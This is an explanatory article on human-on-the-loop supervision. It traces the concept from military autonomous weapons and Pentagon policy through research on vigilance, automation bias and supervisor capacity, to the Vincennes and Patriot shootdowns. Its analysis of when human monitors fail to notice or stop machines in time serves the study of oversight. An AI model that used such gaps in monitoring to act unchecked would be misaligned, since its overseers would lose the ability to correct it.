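# Human-on-the-loop supervision: from military autonomy to AI oversight

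## What is human-on-the-loop supervision, and does it count as human control?

In human-on-the-loop supervision, a machine acts without prior approval for each action, while a person monitors it and can stop it. The "loop" is the machine's cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. Navies have used automatic guns that can work this way since 1980, and the US Air Force adopted the phrase in its drone planning in 2009. People now supervise many AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages) in the same way. The arrangement is appealing because a machine that does not wait for permission is faster, and one person can watch several machines. Governments have argued at the United Nations for more than a decade about whether watching a machine amounts to controlling it.

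Suppose an air-defence radar detects a rocket heading for a military base, and a computer calculates that a gun could hit it. With a human in the loop, the gun fires only after an operator approves the shot. With a human on the loop, the gun fires unless an operator monitoring it vetoes the shot. With the human out of the loop, the gun fires and nobody can intervene. The equipment may be identical in all three cases. The first two differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. If the operator is distracted, a gun that needs approval won't fire and the rocket will land, whereas a gun that fires unless vetoed will shoot even if the target is actually a friendly aircraft.

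A weapon's operator does not always keep the same role. The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has mounted on ships since 1980. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office that rewrote US policy on such weapons in 2023, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that an operator normally controls it directly but can switch it to an automatic mode when more threats arrive than a person can track. The C-RAM, a land version of the same gun, is harder to classify. *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, quotes a US Army publication in which an operator certifies each target, which would put the person in the loop. It also quotes the writer Peter Singer, who says the operator has only a veto and half a second to use it.

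Whether a person is in the loop or on it sometimes depends on how the system is operated. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone that the defence company Anduril has marketed as having an "operator on the loop". The drone can fly a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. That puts the operator in the loop, but a change in operating procedure could move them onto it without any change to the aircraft.

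### Supervisory control and the ten levels

Engineers were working on this kind of supervision before it was called "human-on-the-loop". In the 1960s Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell, at MIT, studied how a person on Earth might operate a robot arm on the Moon. A radio signal takes about two and a half seconds to go there and back, so an operator who steers by hand has to make a small movement, wait to see the result, and move again. They proposed supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for an automated system, monitors it and intervenes when needed, while the system does the moment-to-moment work.

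Sheridan and William Verplank faced a similar difficulty with remote undersea vehicles, whose communication links are slow and patchy. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) sets out ten levels of automation. At level 1 the person makes all the decisions. The computer lists the options at level 2, recommends one at level 3 and selects one at level 4, but the person is free to ignore it. At level 5 the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6 it does so unless the person stops it. From level 7 up the computer does the whole job, and the levels differ mainly in what it tells the person afterwards. It reports everything at level 7, only answers direct questions at level 8, and chooses what to report at level 9. At level 10 it also decides whether to do the job at all.

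Level 5 is human in the loop, and level 6 is the classic form of human on the loop. In the 1978 version of level 6, the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it". In the version that later authors mostly quote, which Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000, the person gets "a restricted time to veto". Neither version specifies how long, so half an hour and half a second to veto both count as level 6, although the person's task is quite different in each case.

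Some human-on-the-loop supervision also fits level 7. The supervisor often learns of an action only as it begins, and can then only stop the rest of it. That may be good enough for a gun that fires bursts at a string of incoming shells, but it is useless when the weapon fires a single missile.

### Why the Air Force moved people onto the loop

The *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) brought these ideas into American military planning. One of its planning assumptions was that robust command and control "creates the capability of supervisory control ('man on the loop')" of unmanned aircraft. The planners were using "man on the loop" as a new name for Sheridan's older term, "supervisory control."

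Their main reason was speed. They thought about combat in terms of the OODA loop, a military model in which each side repeatedly observes, orients, decides and acts, and tries to do so faster than the other. They expected that by 2047 computers would complete the cycle in micro- or nanoseconds, reducing the four steps to two, "perceive and act". A person needs roughly a fifth of a second just to react to a light coming on, so anyone who had to approve each action would take about 200,000 times as long as a microsecond machine, even before any thinking. They therefore forecast that humans would "no longer be 'in the loop' but rather 'on the loop'", monitoring how the machine carried out certain decisions.

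The planners also wanted to reduce manpower by having one operator monitor a swarm of partly autonomous aircraft. They expected that letting one pilot handle several aircraft, together with changes in training and organisation, would cut the number of operators for transit flights by up to 40 percent.

The planners still wanted to keep control. Commanders would set the level of autonomy by type of mission, and sometimes by phase of a mission, much as they set rules of engagement for their troops. People would still be able to override the system "instantaneously". Political and military leaders would decide whether to let machines make lethal decisions, but they would first have to settle the legal and ethical questions.

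The promise of an instant override is hard to reconcile with the forecast of nanosecond decisions, because nobody can veto a decision that fast. A supervisor can stop the aircraft from making further decisions, but that is control over the mission, not over each decision. Even that control depends on a radio link, and the U.S. Air Force planners conceded elsewhere in the document that there is "never a 100 percent guarantee" of a message getting through. If the link drops and the aircraft keeps attacking, the human is out of the loop, even if the programme is labelled human-on-the-loop.

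### What the Pentagon's directive allows

In one of two sets of definitions published in November 2012, Human Rights Watch sorted robotic weapons by the human's position relative to the loop. Weapons with a human in the loop use force only on a human command, those with a human on the loop use force under the oversight of an operator who can override them, and those with a human out of the loop use force without any human input. Human Rights Watch also counted a weapon with a human on the loop as "fully autonomous" if the supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop. This rule has shaped the argument since.

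The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), better known as Directive 3000.09, classified weapons by who selects the target, without using the word "loop". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human operator has selected, which corresponds roughly to having a human in the loop. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Human-supervised weapons are a kind of autonomous weapon. Their operators can intervene and end an engagement, but the weapon can start one without their approval.

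The 2012 text let commanders use human-supervised weapons under the ordinary approval process only for local defence of manned bases, ships, vehicles and aircraft against attacks that could overwhelm defenders by their speed or number. The weapons were not allowed to select people as targets. For nearly every other lethal use of an autonomous weapon, supervised or not, three senior officials had to approve the project before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense could waive most of these conditions for an urgent military need, but not the legal review.

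The systems approved most easily were thus those that give a supervisor the least time to supervise. This makes some sense, because the targets are mostly missiles and shells, the area is small, and a mistaken shot at a piece of falling metal kills no one directly. Human Rights Watch accepted that stationary defensive weapons seem to pose less danger to civilians than mobile, offensive ones, but noted that debris from a successful interception can still cause casualties. The safety of these systems comes mostly from their narrow task and rather little from the human supervisor.

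The Pentagon reissued the directive on 25 January 2023. Horowitz told Breaking Defense at the time that it was "not a major policy change", and the text supports his description. The department clarified the language and the roles of its offices, took account of advances in AI, and replaced the term "human-supervised" with "operator-supervised". It also set up a working group on autonomous weapons, as Emmons (2023) reported in *Defense Department Updates Autonomous Weapons Systems Directive*. The department kept the exemption from senior review for systems that defend bases and ships. It also kept the duty of those who authorise or operate the weapons to act with appropriate care and within the law of war, as Garamone (2023) noted in the official announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapon System Directive*.

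The directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It has never required a human in the loop, though officials and commentators often say it does, and Horowitz has tried to correct them. He gives the example of a missile that an operator launches after a commander has approved the use of force. It flies into an area without communications, so nobody can call it back. There it switches on its seeker, uses a vision algorithm to find an enemy aircraft, and destroys it. In the vocabulary used here, the human is out of the loop from the moment of launch, but Horowitz holds that two people have exercised judgment, the commander in authorising the attack and the operator in firing. He would stop talking about loops altogether, because the term suggests continuous oversight that even conventional weapons do not have.

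His reading of the text is right. It forbids no type of autonomous weapon but requires extra signatures for some. Just Security adds that there are no reports of the United States fielding a fully autonomous offensive weapon, though the Pentagon has never directly denied fielding one.

In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the secretary of war (the administration's title for the secretary of defense) to issue another update to the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the memorandum to 5 June 2026, which put the deadline at 3 September. As of early December, there was no sign that the Pentagon had published the update. An unpublished version may exist, but as far as the public record shows, the 2023 text is still in force.

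### Is a veto control?

Campaigners against autonomous weapons demand "meaningful human control", meaning that people should have real, not nominal, control over the use of force. The American government has consistently rejected the phrase.

Human Rights Watch argues that the laws of war call for human judgment, because telling a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter requires understanding the person's intentions. A human can also feel compassion and hold back. And if something goes wrong, a court can punish a human who made the decision, whereas it would be hard, and arguably unfair, to convict a programmer or a distant commander for a choice the machine made. A supervisor adds these things only if he or she can affect the machine's decision. Singer's C-RAM operator, who has half a second and little inclination to challenge what looks like the machine's better judgment, adds almost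 nothing. Human Rights Watch links this to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to miss what the automation fails to report, without checking other evidence.

This seems correct about nominal supervisors, but Human Rights Watch gives no threshold for when supervision becomes nominal. Half a second may be enough time to tell whether an object on the radar is falling like a mortar shell, but far too little to tell whether a man by the roadside is carrying a rifle or a shovel.

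The American objection is that "control" sets too high a standard. As Horowitz puts it, the phrase implies a level of supervision that many precision-guided weapons now in service do not meet, let alone unguided ones. If control meant the power to stop a weapon at any moment, armies would have lacked it for centuries, because a gunner cannot recall a shell after firing it.

That is a good argument against treating a veto as the test of all control, but a weaker one for doing without a veto when the weapon picks the target. The shell lands where the gunner aimed it, so the gunner's judgment covers the strike. A weapon that selects its own target after launch acts on a judgment about a whole class of targets, and the facts can change on the way. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By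 the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. Under the Pentagon's definitions, it is unclear whether the original approval extends to hunting them down one by one, and what responsibility the commander bears if the hunt goes wrong. A supervisor with a working veto could fill this kind of gap.

"Appropriate levels of human judgment" is also vague and has no agreed definition. Just Security recalls that the US mission to the United Nations described the phrase in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level changes with the circumstances. The government has wanted firmer language in one area, the use of nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, it committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a presidential decision about using them. Horowitz finds the wording awkward but defends it, given how destructive the weapons are. The commitment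 suggests that officials have a clear idea of what "in the loop" means when a mistake would be unacceptable.

Human-on-the-loop supervision can count as human control if the supervisor is able to change the outcome. The Department of Defense set out most of the conditions for this in 2012. The supervisor needs information, which the department said should come through an interface that trained operators readily understand, with traceable feedback on the system's status. The supervisor also needs authority and a means of using it, which the department expressed as clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Finally, the supervisor needs enough time to act. Under the department's definition, the operator of a human-supervised weapon can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even when the weapon has failed.

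One can write the condition on time as an inequality:

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{judge}} + t_{\text{stop}} \le T_{\text{available}}$$

An operator can stop a wrong action only if there is enough time to notice that something is off, work out whether it really is an error, and get a stop command to the machine, including any delay on the link. The available time runs from the first sign of the wrong action to the moment when nobody can stop it. According to Human Rights Watch, the Mantis, a German system for defending bases, can open fire within 4.5 seconds of detecting a target about three kilometres away, at 1,000 rounds a minute. An operator might therefore have to complete all three steps within 4.5 seconds to prevent a wrong first shot, and the system could fire about seventeen rounds in each further second of hesitation. Human Rights Watch could not establish whether the Mantis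 operator, whose job was to monitor, had any power to override the system.

Designers can shorten the time an operator needs to intervene by making the display clearer, or lengthen the time available by restricting the weapon to a small area or making it wait. Experiments are needed to measure how quickly people notice and judge a problem, and people do worse than designers tend to assume. Authority also depends on more than having a stop button, since an operator may trust the machine over his or her own doubts, as some Patriot missile crews did in 2003.

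The White House memorandum of June 2026 requires military AI to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor what a system does and what results, and can take corrective action as needed. This is close to a definition of human-on-the-loop supervision, and it covers the information and authority people need to intervene, but not the time.

### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In 2023 the UN called for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. Just Security notes that the talks failed to produce such a ban partly because of disagreement over definitions.

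The draft text that government experts were negotiating in 2025 calls on states to ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines "judgement", the American term, with "control", the campaigners' term, and each side can read it its own way. The draft's more concrete measures include limits on the types of target and on the area, duration and scale of an operation. Commanders would set these limits before launch. The limits would make an unsupervised weapon more predictable, and a supervised weapon would produce fewer surprises for its supervisor to catch.

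The experts' mandate, which ran to the treaty's review conference in 2026, was to formulate the elements of an instrument by consensus, without prejudging whether it would be a binding treaty or something weaker. Many states want a treaty, but the United States and Russia have resisted binding rules, and under consensus either can hold up a text.

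## How well can a person watch a machine and stop it in time?

To stop a wrong action, a supervisor has to notice it, understand it, decide to intervene and act. The overall chance of failure grows with each step. If a supervisor succeeds nine times in ten at each step, and failures are independent, the supervisor stops only about two-thirds of wrong actions (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

### Noticing

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines missed more blips the longer they had been on watch. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. He had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial one step per second and occasionally jumped two steps. According to Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, the pointer jumped 12 times in 20 minutes, and the longest sessions lasted two hours. The US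 National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that detection fell by about 10 percent within half an hour and then declined more slowly. People who took a half-hour break after the first half hour recovered fully. Psychologists call this decline in people's ability to detect rare signals over time the vigilance decrement.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) concluded from this work that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The computer scientist Adrian Colyer repeats her point in *Ironies of automation* (2020) to warn anyone who expects the driver of a self-driving car to take over in an emergency.

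People's performance at watching for signals does not always decline much over time. *Predicting Human Performance III* (Teichner, 1972) compared 37 vigilance studies and found that, for stationary signals, the loss in performance was small and essentially complete after about 35 minutes. Teichner also thought that most of the studies were badly documented. In some experiments of the 1960s, people watched 6 to 36 sources for several hours and their performance hardly declined, though they still missed many signals.

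The rarity of faults is probably a bigger problem for supervisors than fatigue. People detect a smaller share of signals when they are rarer. Mackworth's signal came every 100 seconds on average, but the supervisor of a reliable machine may wait weeks for a real fault.

It is also unclear what declines. Watchers who report fewer real signals over time often raise fewer false alarms too, which suggests that they have become more reluctant to report rather than less able to see. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, describes a long dispute over this point and adds the possibility that people stop looking at the display for a while. Breaks and feedback on performance both help, even though the cause is unsettled.

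Mackworth's watchers had one task and no machine to help them. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh studied a situation closer to a supervisor's in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Their participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The participants were also supposed to notice when the system failed to deal with a fault. When the system's reliability stayed constant, they caught about 33 percent of its failures. When its reliability alternated between high and low every ten minutes, they caught about 82 percent. In a second experiment, monitoring the gauges was the only task, and people caught nearly all the failures.

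So they could have seen the failures, but they had stopped checking a system that behaved consistently and spent their attention on tasks that seemed to need it more. This reduced monitoring of an automated system that has usually been reliable is called complacency. It is partly a sensible way to divide attention, but it becomes dangerous when nobody else is checking.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested automation bias in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Eighty students flew a simple simulator, half of them with a computer that announced events and told them what to do. All the students had gauges that were always right, and the experimenters warned the aided group that the computer was not always right. According to *Automation*, Skitka's NASA report on the experiment, the computer stayed silent on 6 of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another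 6. The aided students missed 41 percent of the events on which the computer stayed silent, while students with only the gauges missed 3 percent of the same events. The aided students also followed 65 percent of the wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the screen.

Yet the aided group did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84. The results support installing the aid, but they are a bad sign for supervision, because a supervisor is there for the cases where the machine fails. The students guessed that the computer announced about 81 percent of events, when the true figure was 94 percent, so they did not trust it blindly. Those who missed more events were more likely to say that the computer had let them off-load responsibility for the task.

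Professionals do not necessarily do better than students. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulator study in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. The same pilots wrote in a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

The obvious fixes have had mixed results. In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka found no detectable benefit from adding a second crew member, displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction, or telling people that they must check. The second crew member also had multiplication problems to do, so the experiment did not test a dedicated checker. Explaining automation bias to participants reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of 6, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Accountability worked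 better in a later experiment by Skitka's group, where people who had to justify their performance made fewer errors of both kinds, as reported in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006).

A person can miss a problem for reasons other than misplaced trust. Alberdi and colleagues (2009), who studied computer aids in health care, argue that several mechanisms can make a person look over-reliant, and that training and new procedures do not address all of them.

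### Understanding

A supervisor who notices a problem still has to diagnose it and perhaps take over. Bainbridge argued that automation removes the practice these tasks require. An experienced chemical plant operator moves the plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes it oscillate. Manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may control the plant like a novice.

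Knowledge of the plant's current state fades just as quickly. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has only been monitoring the plant and must suddenly take over has no such time and has to act on minimal information. Takeovers also usually happen when something unusual has gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than in normal running. More than three decades later, the accident investigator Strauch (2017) judged in *Ironies of Automation* that these problems remained unresolved.

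Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of this argument in *Out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (1995). The problem named in the title is the difficulty of understanding a situation and taking over after a period of only watching. People chose routes in a navigation task with different amounts of help from an expert system. The help ranged from none to full automation, and one version in between acted unless the person vetoed it. Then the expert system failed and they had to carry on alone. Those with a poorer understanding of the situation took longer to decide. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the problem was the shift from actively to passively processing information, because people absorb less when they watch a decision being made than when they make it.

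A later meta-analysis of 18 studies found the same pattern. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people did worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubt that this applies to real work. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), licensed crews ran a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant with varying amounts of automated help in following procedures. With more automation, the crews were more aware of the situation and handled failures no worse. Jamieson and Skraaning had already reported similar results in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018). In one study, an automatic system took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power. The researchers searched the data for signs that crews had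 lost track of what was happening and identified 17 probable episodes, but still did not find the expected decline.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the 2020 experiment had tested the wrong failure, because a valve in the plant stuck while the automation guiding the crews kept working. Help with procedures may well make a stuck valve easier to deal with. To measure awareness, the experimenters asked operators which readings mattered, not what the readings currently were. With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The operators' own ratings of how far out of the loop they felt did fit the lumberjack effect.

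The first objection is the most damaging, because the supervisor of an autonomous weapon mainly has to catch the machine's own mistakes. But Wickens and colleagues concede that their 18 studies included few professionals doing realistic work. The trade-off is well established for simple laboratory tasks but unproven for trained crews, who know their plant and work together. Skraaning (2024) has since described a simulator laboratory that comes much closer to the experiment needed. It is designed for studying failures of the automation itself, including cases where the automation masks a fault in the plant from its operators.

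### Deciding and acting before it is too late

The time condition from the previous section becomes, with judging split into understanding and deciding:

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} \le T_{\text{available}}$$

Each time on the left varies, so an average within the limit doesn't guarantee that the supervisor will act in time. If the four steps take 12 seconds on average and the limit is 15, the supervisor can still be late if one step is slow. If the supervisor never notices the problem, the total on the left is effectively infinite.

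In missile defence, an operator may not have enough time to intervene, because the attacker sets the limit. A missile travelling at one kilometre per second comes ten kilometres closer while an operator thinks for ten seconds, and beyond some point the interceptor can no longer reach it. In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan report that operators of the Patriot, an American air-defence system, had about 15 seconds to veto a launch in its automatic mode. The researchers considered this too little time to deal with false radar targets and to check by other means whether an aircraft was friendly. Elsewhere, Cummings gives the figure as ten seconds.

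Lack of time also affects the decision itself. Suppose that a real missile would kill 20 people on the ground, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill its crew of two. An operator who thinks the target is friendly with probability $p$ saves more lives on average by vetoing only if

$$2p > 20(1-p), \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > 0.91.$$

The numbers are invented, but they show why even an alert and conscientious operator may let a doubtful shot go ahead. Gathering enough evidence to be more than 91 percent sure takes time, so operators who can veto only when they are that sure will not catch many errors in 15 seconds.

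Software that trades shares or defends a computer network acts even faster. It can complete an action in milliseconds, so a supervisor can at best stop the next one.

### How many machines can one person supervise?

The Air Force planners of 2009 hoped that one operator could monitor a whole swarm. Robotics researchers, notably Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich at Brigham Young University, developed a simple way to estimate how many autonomous systems one person can supervise effectively, a number they called fan-out.

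It depends on two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a system can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long the supervisor must spend on it before it can work alone again. Each system therefore goes through a cycle lasting NT + IT and takes up IT of the supervisor's time in each cycle. The number of systems that fit is

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT + IT}{IT} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1.$$

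If a drone can fly alone for 90 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, its fan-out, the number of such drones one person can supervise, is 90/15 + 1 = 7. Seven drones at 15 seconds each fill the whole 105-second cycle, so the supervisor has no free time.

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, and her colleagues pointed out that systems also spend time waiting for attention. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), she and Paul Mitchell counted three kinds of waiting. The supervisor needs time to get back into a drone's situation after dealing with another. A drone may have to queue while the supervisor is busy. Or the supervisor may fail to realise that it needs help at all. Adding the waiting time (WT) gives

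$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1.$$

With 15 seconds of waiting, the same drones give a fan-out of 90/(15 + 15) + 1 = 4.

In simulations, accounting for the time drones spend waiting for help cut the estimated number that one supervisor could handle by up to 67 percent, mainly because the supervisor didn't realise that a drone needed help. Even with the operator on the loop, the estimate fell by 36 percent. Greater autonomy shortens the queue of drones waiting for help, but the supervisor can still fail to notice the drones in it.

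Cummings and colleagues report that, in an experiment with simulated Tomahawk missiles, operators who could redirect missiles in flight did significantly worse with 16 than with 8 or 12, at both a slow and a fast pace of work. They mention a similar limit of about 16 aircraft in air traffic control studies, but warn against applying it to every task.

Fan-out is also an estimate for steady work, but faults can happen at the same time, so a supervisor with a fan-out of seven may not be able to stop seven simultaneous mistakes. If jamming confuses all seven drones in the example at once and each needs 15 seconds of the supervisor's attention, the last one waits 90 seconds.

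### Cummings's case for certification

Cummings did not oppose supervision at first. In *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004), she argued that time pressure makes automation bias worse, because people stop looking for evidence against an answer the computer has already given. She recommended automating less in changeable, high-risk settings and keeping people actively involved. Two years later, she warned that a computer interface can act as a "moral buffer" that distances people psychologically from the harm they do, and that operators who feel the machine is in charge may stop feeling responsible for what it does.

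People find it hard to stay attentive when they have little to do. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013), Cummings and her colleagues had people supervise a simulated team of unmanned vehicles for four hours. The vehicles needed input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and the participants spent almost half the time distracted. The best performer was attentive for most of the session. The second best scored only 1 percent lower despite being distracted for nearly a third of it, and checked the screen at regular intervals. This suggests that people can be distracted and still perform well when a task can wait a few minutes. If a supervisor had only 15 seconds to veto an action, the outcome would depend heavily on whether the fault came before or after they looked back at the screen.

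By 2019 Cummings favored a different remedy. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons: Meaningful Human Control or Meaningful Human Certification?*, she argued that requiring a human to control a weapon at the last moment is falsely reassuring, because people react slowly and readily defer to computers. She wanted people to decide on the military objective and to certify the weapon before it is used, through rigorous tests showing that it does better than a human would in similar circumstances.

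A weapon that relies on computer vision to find moving targets would have trouble meeting this standard. Cummings has often criticised computer vision for failing in conditions unlike those it learned from. Certification would also require many tests. Even if a weapon makes no mistakes in testing, it takes about 3,000 independent trials to show with 95 percent confidence that its error rate is below one in a thousand. That result holds only for conditions like those of the tests, and an enemy will try to create different ones.

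Those who want human control at the time of use object that the law of war applies to each attack. An attacker must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and both can change within minutes. Testers who certify a weapon in peacetime cannot know that a bus full of civilians will stop beside its target. In its 2021 position on autonomous weapons, the International Committee of the Red Cross therefore called for effective human supervision, with people able to intervene and deactivate a weapon in time, and for limits on its targets and on where and how long it operates.

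The psychological evidence supports Cummings most strongly for weapons that leave a supervisor only seconds, where a last-moment veto adds little and safety has to come from testing and restrictions on use. It supports her much less for a drone that circles for twenty minutes before striking, because a supervisor with a clear picture and few other drones to watch has time to see the bus. The experiments also don't show that a weapon too fast to supervise should be in service at all. Cummings would certify such a weapon if it passed her tests, while the Red Cross would rule out some of them, including any designed to target people, however well they performed.

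## What happened when supervised automation failed, and who was blamed?

Accident investigations show how trained people performed when lives were at stake, whereas volunteers in a laboratory know that nobody will die if they miss a signal. Investigators can sometimes use recorded data to check what operators thought they had seen.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar to computers and missiles. Aegis can fire by itself while a person watches, but that morning the captain, William Rogers, decided to fire and turned the key, so he was in the loop rather than on it. His task still resembled that of a supervisor with a veto, because he had minutes to work out whether a target on the system's screens was an enemy.

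The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. The two accounts diverged within three minutes of takeoff.

| Ship's time | Distance (nautical miles) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or later recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:47 | 47 | Aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas airport, civilian transponder code | Unknown, assumed enemy |
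| 9:50 | 34 | Climbing past 6,000 feet, civilian code only | Iranian F-14 fighter |
| 9:52 | 20 | Climbing past 10,000 feet | F-14 ignoring radio warnings |
| 9:53 | 16 | 11,230 feet, climbing | Descending (reports began shortly afterwards) |
| 9:54 | 10 | 12,950 feet, climbing, 385 knots | About 7,800 feet, descending, 445 knots |

The F-14 label came from a mistake with the ship's identification equipment, which sends a radio query and displays the code that an aircraft's transponder returns. An operator aimed the query at the airport as the airliner took off and left it there for almost 90 seconds. A military aircraft on the ground probably answered, and the operator mistook its code for the airliner's. Another sailor checked the timetable for civilian flights and found no match. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), the room was dark, the airport was in a different time zone and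 the flight was 27 minutes late.

The false descent is harder to explain. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude, which appeared only on small read-outs at individual consoles. Rogers left those to his specialists and concentrated on the Iranian gunboats his ship was fighting. His air-warfare adviser had a read-out directly in front of him but did not look at it before passing on a petty officer's shouted reports of a descent. "I had no reason to doubt them," he testified. Navy medical specialists suggested that the petty officer, convinced he was tracking a fighter, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit an attack.

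Cox, who directed the Navy's history office, blames a reused track number. Aegis had first labelled the airliner 4474, then changed its number to 4131 and gave 4474 to an American jet descending towards a distant carrier. When Rogers asked about 4474, he got accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner. The investigators had ruled out a mix-up of track numbers on the data link between ships, but their timeline shows an operator calling up 4474 at 448 knots, very close to the speed the crew reported for the airliner. The reused number doesn't explain the 7,800-foot altitude, which the airliner passed through 33 seconds after the missile hit it.

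Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was probably not decisive, since even a climbing aircraft could have attacked from that distance.

Rogers had known about the aircraft for about 3 minutes 40 seconds when he decided to fire. He had planned to fire at 20 miles but held off until it was about 10 miles away, which gave his crew roughly another minute and a half to find the error. One officer had already stood up and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The clearest case of deference to Aegis that morning was on a nearby frigate, USS Sides, which didn't have the system. Its captain judged the aircraft harmless, but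 Cox writes that he kept this to himself because he assumed that Aegis gave the Vincennes a better picture than his own.

Rogers also created some of the time pressure himself. Cox reports that Rogers had chased the gunboats into Iranian waters, against standing orders, after one of them fired near his helicopter. The chase put the ship close to a busy airport during a gunfight.

The investigators concluded that if Rogers had relied on Aegis alone, he might not have fired. This is nearly the opposite of automation bias, since the crew believed one another over the computer. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, overstates what the system did when it says Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. Aegis recorded a civilian code and a steady climb, but it could not tell one type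 of aircraft from another, and a fighter can transmit a civilian code. Whether Aegis would have fired on the airliner without human control would have depended on the firing rules the crew had entered.

### The Patriot shootdowns

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries engaged eleven targets. Nine were ballistic missiles. The other two were allied aircraft, whose three crew members died after the system misidentified the aircraft as threats and its operators accepted the identification.

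The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. As it began its descent, Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar) heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They queried the aircraft's transponder, got no reply and fired.

The British board of inquiry found failures in the missile classification rules, the aircraft and the battery, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The classification rules covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, though they could have been limited to those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure, that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery lacked the codes for a second, simpler identification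 check that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so it had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked access to the wider air picture.

Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because Patriot would have reclassified it when the aircraft's flight path changed. But if the target had been a real missile, waiting could have killed the Patriot crew, who had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile, which suggests they were in the loop. Requiring their approval did not prevent the launch, because they relied on the same classification that would have triggered an automatic one.

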